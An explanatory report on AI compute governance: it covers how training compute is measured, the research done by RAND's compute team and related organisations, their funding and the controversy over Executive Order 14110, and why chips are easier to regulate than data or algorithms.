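# Compute Governance as a Research Area: RAND's Compute Team and the Questions It Studies

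## What AI compute is and how it is counted

Compute governance is the study and practice of using computing power to influence how people develop and use artificial intelligence. "Compute" means both the computing power that trains and runs AI models and the hardware that supplies it. Governments already subsidise chip factories and restrict sales of the most powerful chips to rival countries, and they have required companies to report very large computations. A research field has grown up around these policies, and the compute team at RAND, a US policy research organisation, works on most of its main questions. The research relies on a few units and simple arithmetic.

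### Chips, clusters, training and inference

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Algorithms determine which operations to perform on the data, and compute performs them. For a modern AI model, these operations are mostly multiplications and additions. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To produce an output, a computer multiplies the input by these numbers and sums the results, layer by layer.

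Most of these sums can be done at the same time, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them in sequence. AI chips are designed for this kind of parallel work. According to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), they are much more efficient at it than the CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. The field's standard example is Nvidia's H100, which has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and draws up to 700 watts.

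A large model needs more than one chip. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024, is old by now, but it is a useful example because Meta published its figures. At two bytes per parameter, the model fills 810 gigabytes, so it would take more than ten H100s just to hold it.

Developers therefore connect many chips into a cluster, which can work on one task as if it were a single machine. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's cluster. Each server holds eight H100s, connected by Nvidia's short-range NVLink, which carries up to 900 gigabytes per second. Two servers share a rack, 192 racks make a pod of 3,072 chips, and eight pods in one building make a cluster of about 24,000 chips. The training run used up to 16,000 of them. The network between servers is much slower, at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, so Meta's engineers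 divided the work to keep the heaviest exchanges of data inside a server. The chips also have to work in sync, and one failure can force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days, the team counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or nearly eight a day.

A cluster can do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model from data. In its main stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, without changing its parameters.

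A single answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but a popular model produces a great many answers. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already took up most AI compute. Training and inference also strain the hardware differently. Dean uses memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from its memory, to calculate inference, while the rest of the forecast uses processing power. The boundary is a bit blurry because developers also run models as part of training. During Llama 3's post-training, Meta's team typically had a model write between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt and kept the best one as training material.

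### An amount and a speed

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. It measures an amount of work. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a chip or a cluster does that work. The relation is the same as between kilometres and kilometres per hour, but the notation invites mistakes, because many writers use "FLOPs" for the plural and "FLOPS" for the speed. The guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) gives the conversion:

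amount of work (FLOP) = speed (FLOP/s) × time (seconds)

An H100 that performs 989 trillion operations per second can do at most 3.56 × 10^18 operations (FLOP) in an hour.

Regulators need to measure both the total operations in a training run and the speed of a building's computing cluster. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at the limit would need about 100,000 H100s, and at full speed it would perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

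No cluster runs at full speed, though, and a chip's listed full speed depends on the type of calculation. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. An asterisk notes that this figure assumes "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips a fixed share of numbers that are zero. For ordinary, dense calculations the speed is half as high, which is where the 989 trillion comes from. Using the larger number for dense calculations overstates a cluster's capacity by a factor of two.

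A chip's speed also depends on the number format. The H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, though 8-bit numbers are less precise. Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps the most widely used public data on AI compute. Its methods page, *Estimation*, counts all operations equally, whatever their number format. Two training runs with the same FLOP total can therefore need quite different amounts of chip time.

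Chips run below their peak speed partly because they sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent. Meta reached 38 to 43 per cent, or roughly 400 trillion useful operations per second on each H100.

### How much compute a training run takes

For language models there is a rule of thumb that needs only two inputs:

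training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. That is the forward pass. The software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass costs about twice as much, 4 FLOP per parameter, because at each layer the software must calculate corrections both for the parameters and for the values that the layer received. Two and four make six, and the total repeats for every token. (If the developer goes through the same data more than once, each pass counts again.)

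Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total, quite possibly from the same formula, so the match proves little. The hardware offers a better test. Suppose that 16,000 H100s work at 40 per cent utilisation:

16,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s

(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ (6.3 × 10^18) ≈ 6 million seconds, or about 70 days

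The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the model, which would keep 16,000 chips busy for 80 days. Interruptions explain much of the difference between 70 and 80 days. Meta's team reports that useful training filled somewhat more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time, which would stretch 70 days to as many as 77. At 40 per cent utilisation, 30.84 million GPU-hours come to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16 per cent above the rule-of-thumb figure.

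Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out two methods for outsiders. One counts the operations from the model's size and data, and the other multiplies chips, time, peak speed and utilisation. Epoch AI prefers the first where the details are available, since the second usually involves a guess about utilisation. Many developers publish neither set of details. Researchers can then compare a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know, or piece together an estimate from news reports, but the errors become large. Epoch AI labels its best estimates "confident", meaning they have a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of three. Its worst are "speculative", which allows for a factor of 31 in either direction, and they include the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 because it depends on second-hand reporting. A law based on a FLOP total will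 therefore work far better with the developer's own records than with outside estimates.

The rule also needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the formula should use only the active parameters, those that process a given token. For example, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would make the answer about thirty times too high.

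Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 13 times the total for Llama 3.1 405B, and it would have taken Meta's 16,000 chips two and a half years. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

### Adding up different chips

A training run's compute can be given as a total number of FLOP, but a country or company has a stock of many kinds of chips. To measure that stock, researchers convert each chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power, so that a five-year-old processor doesn't count as much as this year's best one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed in dense 8-bit operations by the H100's. Dean's conversion uses total processing performance, the measure of chip power in US export rules.

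Counting in H100-equivalents can give quite a different result from counting chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. The number of chips had risen by about 65 per cent in a quarter, but their total computing power had doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

Like FLOP/s, H100-equivalents measure potential speed; they don't measure how long or how well anyone uses the chips. They also capture only arithmetic, so using them alone to estimate how many AI agents a country could run would be misleading. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud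 companies, so data on who owns chips doesn't show who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate dataset for the compute that developers use, whoever owns it.

### What governments can do with compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, defines compute governance as "using compute as a lever to pursue AI policy goals". Compute attracts policy attention because chips, unlike data or algorithms, are physical objects that can be counted and withheld. The paper distinguishes three such uses of compute.

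Visibility means knowing who is building and running powerful AI. A government might require cloud companies to identify and report customers who rent very large amounts of compute. Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what purpose. The United States and the United Kingdom, for example, have set up public research computing programmes because universities cannot afford what the large companies buy. Enforcement means using compute to make sure rules are followed, and the proposals for it are more speculative. One is a chip that can form fast connections with only a small number of others, so that nobody could assemble thousands of them into a training cluster. Another is a cryptographic "start switch" for the riskiest training runs, which several parties would have to activate together.

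Export controls fit under more than one heading because they limit who gets chips and also enforce a government's policy against a rival. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance has dangers, since monitoring can expose private or commercial information and whoever controls the compute gains power that they may abuse. They also note that several people who wrote the full report worked at OpenAI, and call suspicion of bias for that reason "healthy".

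In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on chips and other commercial goods and technology. An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular destination or customer. In January 2026, BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and individuals that need a licence to receive specified items, and their applications usually face a presumption of denial, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016).

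### The questions the field asks

- Who does this research, and what does each group work on?
- Is compute really easier to govern than data or algorithms, and will it stay that way?
- How much of it exists, who owns it, and how much electricity does it need?
- Which companies does an AI chip depend on before it reaches a buyer, and at what point should the law treat a chip as controlled?
- What should the rules be for countries that are neither close allies nor rivals, and for customers who rent chips across a border?
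- Do export controls achieve what their authors want from them?
- Should a certain amount of training compute bring legal duties with it, and if so, how much?
- Can a chip report where it is, or limit what its owner does with it?
- Could inspectors check what a large data centre has been computing without learning its owner's secrets?
- Which answers does the evidence support so far, and which remain guesses?

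## RAND's compute team and the other groups in the field

Compute governance is a small field, and the same people have worked at several of its organisations. Lennart Heim, for example, led RAND's compute team until recently. He has a background in computer engineering, co-founded Epoch AI and was a senior research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to the *About* page on his website.

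### From GovAI to CAST

GovAI is a research organisation with branches in the United States and Britain. Its list of Lennart Heim's papers includes several comments on government plans. When the UK government published its Future of Compute Review, GovAI welcomed it but objected that it left out how to make sure people use compute responsibly. Other papers on the list address that question. One proposes that the US government require cloud companies to check who their customers are, much as banks must. Another proposes a wider role for cloud companies in regulation, including securing infrastructure and keeping records that help inform policymakers. Heim also asked why regulators use training compute to identify risky models if it is only a crude proxy for risk.

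RAND is a nonprofit that has advised governments for about 80 years, and US military and security agencies are among its largest clients. Lennart Heim led compute research in its Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), according to Just Security's *Lennart Heim*, and taught AI policy at RAND's graduate school. TASP studied how technologies with both civilian and military uses change the competition between states. By 2024 Heim had written *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* with Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and four others. The working paper, listed in RAND's *Daniel Gonzales*, is about technical features that might allow the government to exempt certain chips from export controls.

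On 1 October 2025, RAND merged TASP with its Meselson Center, which worked mainly on biological threats, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). CAST belongs to RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, which also houses a China centre and a centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026). Sella Nevo, an information security expert who came from Google, directs CAST.

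Compute is one of eight research areas that RAND lists for the centre, alongside AI and energy, AI security and several areas of biology. The stated aim of the compute work is to quantify the compute that frontier AI (the most capable models) needs and to find out how compute can serve as a tool for AI policy.

Heim has since left and works as an independent researcher in Washington, still on semiconductors and AI policy. In November 2026, RAND's *Staff* page named heads for AI policy, AI security, biorisk, and AI in biology, but none for compute. This doesn't show that the team has closed, because the page also named no head for AI and energy, a subject on which CAST had published a full report in March 2026.

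Compute may have become less prominent at the centre, though the evidence is limited. In RAND's July interview *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo describes a recent study as especially important. The study makes recommendations for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. It falls under AI security, as does the centre's well-known research on protecting model weights (a trained model's parameters).

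### Who does the work, and what RAND has published

The latest RAND publication directly about compute, *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), examines whether data centres in different places could train a single model together. A year earlier, Maximilian Negele had co-written *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025), a submission to the European Commission that recommends how the EU should close its gap in compute. Shamir and Negele did that work within TASP and thank Heim and Konstantin Pilz for comments, so RAND's compute research already had a European side while Heim was there.

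A separate group of researchers studies electricity. *Expanding U.S. Net Available Power Capacity by 2030*, a 2025 report by Ismael Arciniegas Rueda, Robin Wang and others, covers what stops the American grid from growing. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) covers the international side of AI and energy, and *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, 2025) covers large grid projects. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (March 2026) compares 22 American sites.

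Compute researchers had also written about power. Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Heim forecast demand in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025). The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites it in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Two shorter papers answered US government requests for public comment. *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production*, by Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues (2025), contributed to the preparation of a national AI action plan, and RAND's *Locating AI Data Centers on DOE Land* (2025) addressed the Department of Energy's plan to offer federal land.

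Heim's own RAND writing on exports and competition was short and closely tied to the news. In January 2025, RAND's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explained a new set of American export rules. That spring, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (Heim, 2025) argued that total compute is where the United States keeps its lead. Pilz and Heim also wrote a commentary on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which RAND's newsletter *Policy Currents* recommended. The two worked with Epoch AI on measurement, and Epoch published *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which they wrote with Robi Rahman and James Sanders.

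Other RAND researchers have worked on chips and enforcement. Gabriel Kulp, a RAND fellow, has worked on hardware-enabled mechanisms and on ways to verify agreements about AI, the subject of a 2025 RAND working paper. His MATS profile adds that he is starting to build prototypes of secure computing infrastructure. Ashley Lin studies whether export controls work and how a conflict over Taiwan would affect the supply of compute, according to her profile in The Wire China. Just Security describes Konstantin F. Pilz as a research assistant who works on data-centre power and AI efficiency. These profiles are undated, so some of the three may since have moved to other work. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) uses economics to model when controls stop working.

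Some RAND publications are more authoritative than others. Its research reports go through peer review. Working papers share early results, and RAND approves them for circulation without peer review or professional editing. Expert Insights are short papers in which specialists comment on current policy questions, and commentaries are opinion articles. Shamir and Negele's submission counts as testimony, and they say they did no original research for it.

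| Question | Publication | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute exists, and who has it? | Pilz, Rahman, Sanders and Heim on AI supercomputers (2025) | Published by Epoch AI |
| | Heim on Chinese models and US compute (2025) | Commentary |
| | Pilz and Heim on DeepSeek (2025) | Commentary |
| | Shamir and Negele on the EU's compute gap (2025) | Testimony |
| | Andersson Lipcsey and Negele on training across European sites (2026) | Report |
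| How much power does it need? | Pilz, Mahmood and Heim on future demand (2025) | Report |
| | Mahmood and colleagues on US energy policy (2025) | Working paper |
| | RAND on data centres on federal land (2025) | Working paper |
| | Kalra and colleagues on energy and geopolitics (2025) | Working paper |
| | Arciniegas Rueda, Wang and others on barriers to grid growth (2025) | Report |
| | Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues on large grid projects (2025) | Expert Insights |
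| | RAND on 22 possible sites (2026) | Report |
| Which countries may buy chips? | RAND on the AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | Expert Insights |
| Do controls work? | Sytsma on the economics of controls (2026) | Report |
| Can chips limit their own use? | Kulp, Gonzales, Heim and others on hardware-enabled mechanisms (2024) | Working paper |
| Can outsiders check compliance? | Working paper on verifying AI agreements (2025) | Working paper |

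Most of the reports are about electricity or Europe. RAND has mainly published working papers and short expert papers on the questions closest to compute governance in the narrow sense, such as limits built into chips, verification, and export rules for third countries. These papers may be right, but they are best read as early contributions to a debate.

### The other groups

Epoch AI is known for measurement. It publishes data on training runs and chip sales, as well as analyses that bear directly on policy, such as one of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year. People who disagree about export controls can use the same Epoch AI figures.

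The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) probably has the closest counterpart to RAND's team. IAPS's *Compute Policy* lists eight people who work on hardware-enabled mechanisms, supply chain security and technical ways to enforce export controls. They have published a design for verifying the location of existing chips and a catalogue of evidence on smuggling into China.

Three other American organisations concentrate on export controls and their enforcement. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank, wants the United States to keep chips from China and sell them readily to allies. CNAS (2026) argues that, during a chip shortage, every chip that goes to China is one fewer for American companies and allied countries. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) argues for partnerships abroad that would spread American computing infrastructure.

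The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University focuses more on data. It published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, in September 2026. It had earlier surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about their computing needs and estimated the capacity of a US public research programme at about 5,000 H100s. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) runs an AI Chip Export Control Initiative, which follows changes in the rules. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, for example, covers the reopening of chip sales to China in January 2026 and proposals in Congress to restrict remote access.

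GovAI mainly studies regulation, specifically who should have legal duties and what should trigger them. Two other groups are better known for work on verification, or how one party can check that another is keeping an agreement about AI. One is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, part of the University of Oxford. The other is the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that spent most of its history on the theory of AI alignment. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, so its team is particularly interested in how they could enforce a halt.

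Three other groups approach compute through strategy and industrial policy. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace treats it as a matter of foreign policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) pays more attention to how export controls affect companies. In November 2026 it held a discussion, *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), about the effects of a new American remote-access rule on industry and on competition with China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which works on innovation policy, has calculated how much production is lost to chip exports. It estimates that if the supply of high-bandwidth memory cannot grow, making 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips for China could delay about 75,000 of the newer B200s.

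These groups take different views of export controls. CNAS and IFP stress what the United States loses when it sells to China. In the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home. Sytsma at RAND similarly finds that controls can delay the spread of a technology but may not contain it permanently.

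Still, the groups are not fully independent of one another. Heim helped found Epoch AI and remains an adjunct fellow at GovAI. Onni Aarne, the research lead of IAPS's compute team, commented on RAND Europe's submission to the Commission. When several of these groups agree, they may be drawing on the same data and conversations.

### Who pays for CAST

RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year. About $334 million (71 per cent) came from US federal agencies and about $91 million (19 per cent) from gifts and foundations. CAST depends more on donors than RAND as a whole does, and much of its research is "independently initiated", meaning that RAND chose the subject and no client ordered the study.

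In July 2025, Shamir and Negele named ten philanthropic supporters of TASP, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk; the grant adviser Longview; Good Ventures; and Open Philanthropy. The last two were largely the same source of money, because Open Philanthropy recommended the grants made by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, and RAND's current list of donors uses that name.

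Some of the sums are public. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a gift of $6 million to TASP. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024) adds $2.5 million for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records another $2.5 million in May 2025, divided among the training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave TASP about $1 million of Tallinn's money in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. RAND publishes revenue only for the whole organisation, so these figures don't show what share of CAST's budget any one donor provides.

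Formally, Open Philanthropy gave its three gifts for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. RAND also states that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. That assurance doesn't cover the choice of subject, which donors clearly do influence. Open Philanthropy made the $6 million gift under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and it presumably would not have given the same money for a study of farm subsidies.

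### The dispute over influence

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played an important part in drafting Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order requiring companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarises the story and its complaints that a research organisation had helped write the rules and that much of its AI funding came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and counts advanced AI among the gravest risks.

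Matheny acknowledged that RAND helped the White House draft the order, but accounts differ on how much it contributed. Senator Ted Cruz set them out in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, whereas Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which contains the reporting rules for compute. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress in 2023. This overlap doesn't show that RAND wrote those provisions, because the White House could have read the testimony and agreed with it.

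An AI researcher told Politico, in a passage quoted by the conservative website Liberty Nation, that helping an administration write down its own priorities is technical assistance, but that acting as the "initial recommender" of key provisions made RAND an "influence operation". RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that the organisation exists to do research on important questions and share it. That is a fair reply, since governments often ask think tanks for draft language, but it doesn't settle whether the public should have known about the drafting when the order came out.

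Cruz went further and claimed that RAND had close ties to large technology companies that stood to benefit from the order. He made a similar complaint about AI fellows, outside experts who work temporarily in government with support from organisations linked to technology donors. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports these charges but cautions that such ties don't show that donors dictated anyone's opinions. Matheny's career helps explain the suspicion. He was the founding director of CSET, which began with a large Open Philanthropy grant, and then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before taking over RAND.

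The compute rules themselves are weak evidence that RAND was serving large AI companies. The threshold of 10^26 operations put the reporting duty on the few developers that could afford such a run and exempted smaller ones. Large companies handle paperwork more easily than newcomers, but no newcomer was close to that threshold in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the rules RAND helped write are no longer in force.

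The concentration of funding is a more serious problem, and it extends well beyond RAND, since Open Philanthropy has also been a major funder of GovAI and Epoch AI. If one funder's staff believe that advanced AI is dangerous and that compute is a promising way to control it, researchers who share this view will find it easier to get funded than researchers who think compute is a distraction, even if nobody alters a finding. Open Philanthropy's money hasn't produced uniform opinions, though. CSET, which it has also funded, has published work arguing that spending on compute could not keep growing as it had and that progress might come to depend more on smaller, more efficient models. Still, a change of mind at a single funder could shrink much of the field.

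### How people enter the field

RAND takes in newcomers as fellows, graduate students and staff. Kulp and Lin were Technology and Security Policy Fellows. Doctoral students at the RAND School of Public Policy can work on RAND projects while they study. RAND's profile *Aris Richardson* describes one such student, who is also an assistant policy researcher interested in compute regulation. Some staff jobs run for a fixed term. RAND's *Technical AI Policy Associate*, a 2025 advertisement for a job at TASP, was for someone who could contribute to research, support decision-makers or do technical work. CAST also offers residencies, but the one described in RAND's *Associate AI Security Resident* is in AI security and involves tasks such as building software to test what AI systems can do in cyberattacks.

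Elsewhere, people often enter the field through short fellowships. Hamish Low and Dave Banerjee, both research associates on IAPS's compute team, did the IAPS fellowship and GovAI's summer fellowship before they joined. Banerjee had also taken part in ARENA, a course in the engineering side of AI safety, and SPAR, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers for part-time projects. Mentors at MATS, a longer research programme, include Kulp.

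Researchers come to this work from different fields. Gonzales has a doctorate in theoretical physics, Kulp is a computer scientist, Pilz studied biology before security studies, and Richardson studied psychology. IAPS's team includes a former programmer, a lawyer who worked in the Senate and the White House, a former head of AI policy at the British Treasury, and two people who came from BIS.

The research questions require a mix of expertise. Estimating a country's stock of chips requires someone who can read hardware specifications and judge poor data. A proposal for a chip that reports its location needs an engineer who can think of ways to cheat the location check and someone who knows whether BIS has the legal power to require the feature. Research on power supply needs people who understand electricity grids, which may be why RAND's energy papers mostly have different authors from its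 chip papers.

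## Why compute looks easier to govern than data or algorithms

Most product regulation concerns how people use products, but Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why such rules alone would not prevent the worst harms from AI. A single copy of a trained model runs on little hardware, so nobody can reliably find every copy, especially after a theft or a public release of the weights. A model can also do damage far from where it runs, for example if someone uses it to design a dangerous virus and emails the design abroad. A government that wants to act earlier has to focus on the inputs developers use to make models. Of these, Sastry and colleagues think compute is the best to regulate, because it matters so much for the most capable models and because four properties make it easy to control.

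### Does compute matter that much?

The evidence is mostly historical. The compute behind notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so developers made up the difference by spending more, and presumably kept doing so because it worked. Sastry and colleagues also cite "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argues that simple methods with more computing power repeatedly outperformed systems in which researchers had tried to build human knowledge by hand.

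Scaling laws are measured patterns in how a model's error at predicting the next token falls as training compute, model size and data grow. The error follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by roughly the same percentage. The laws are worse at predicting particular skills, which can appear suddenly.

The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes less than half of AI's progress to larger training runs and more spending on data. If that is right, control over chips gives less control over AI than the growth figures suggest. But algorithms also depend on compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute slows both. The model's assumptions rule out runaway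 software improvement without more hardware, so it can't be used to judge whether that is possible.

### The four properties

The first property is detectability. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling, and its owner needs a very large building, planning permission and a grid connection. Only about 140 data centres in the world had more than 100 megawatts in 2023, according to an estimate that Sastry and colleagues cite. A dataset or an algorithm sits on a disk and gives no outward sign. Still, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Most large data centres also do ordinary computing, and a satellite photograph doesn't show whether a model is training inside, or which one.

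Compute is also excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. While one person uses all of a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. But copying data or an algorithm costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed. If a hacker steals time on a cluster, the owner can throw the hacker out, but a thief who copies an algorithm keeps it.

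Compute is also easier to measure than data or algorithms. Anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed, which gives an upper limit on what their owner can compute. A dataset's size in gigabytes doesn't show how useful it is. Lennart Heim said in a 2023 podcast interview that developers sometimes train twice on Wikipedia because the text is good, and try to leave out the web forum 4chan altogether (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). Algorithms have no natural unit. Talent is hard to measure too, since citation counts vary between fields and favour older researchers.

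Finally, very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so a regulator only has to deal with a few firms and governments. Heim called excludability and quantifiability "fundamental features" of compute, but described the concentrated supply chain as a "state of affairs", which could change, though he didn't expect it to soon.

Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the finished model, on all four properties:

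| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The last column suggests an alternative to governing compute. So few companies can train the best models that a regulator could deal with them directly. The regulator could still use compute to find developers who don't come forward and to check what the others report.

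### The comparison with uranium

Supporters of compute governance often compare chips with uranium. Miners dig up ore, mills process it, and centrifuges enrich the uranium to a low level for power stations or a high level for bombs. In AI, factories make chips and developers use them to train models, some of which may be dangerous. Both processes include a slow and expensive physical step that outsiders can watch.

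Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency already keep accounts of nuclear material from the mine to disposal, and check them through inspections, serial numbers and remote monitoring. They watch enrichment capacity most closely because it determines "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could make enough material for one bomb. The number of chips a developer has similarly limits how quickly it can train a model. Meta's 16,000 H100s, at 40 per cent utilisation, would need about six months for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Chips are easier to govern in one respect, because some steps in making them depend on a single company, while every item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of goods with both civilian and military uses has at least six manufacturers.

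Sastry and colleagues point out where the comparison fails. Uranium is radioactive, so border guards can detect it and inspectors can check its composition from its emissions, whereas chips give off no such signal. A chip is also more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and can be reused. Today's nuclear rules also took decades and several international crises to develop.

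The most serious difference from nuclear weapons is that someone who steals a model's weights can skip the training run and use the model with only moderate skill and far less hardware. A thief with a nuclear weapon design would still need uranium. Controls on thousands of chips can therefore fail if a single file leaks.

A bomb requires a minimum amount of enriched uranium, so inspectors know roughly what quantity to worry about. But nobody knows of a similar minimum for the compute needed for a dangerous model, and the amount needed for any given capability keeps falling.

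### The access effect and the performance effect

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a model that could classify 93 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, correctly. In 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain such falls with two functions:

operations = f_h(dollars)

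performance = f_a(operations) = f_a(f_h(dollars))

The first function, f_h, represents hardware and describes how many operations a given sum of money buys. The second, f_a, represents algorithms and describes how good a model those operations produce. Both improve over time. This lowers the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, so more people can afford it (the access effect). It also raises the performance that a fixed budget buys, for large developers as well as small ones (the performance effect).

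If models gain a new ability once their performance passes a certain level, the company with the largest budget reaches that level first. A few years later a medium-sized company can afford to reach it, and eventually an individual can. By then the first company has much better models, so it can stay ahead even as abilities spread.

The gap between leading developers and everyone else may widen or narrow. Leading developers have increased their spending faster than others, and they now keep many of their algorithms secret, so they get more out of each improvement. But some tasks leave little room for improvement. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from more compute there, and everyone else can catch up. People can also get an ability without training anything, by downloading a model's published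 weights or paying to use it over the internet.

### How fast the cost falls

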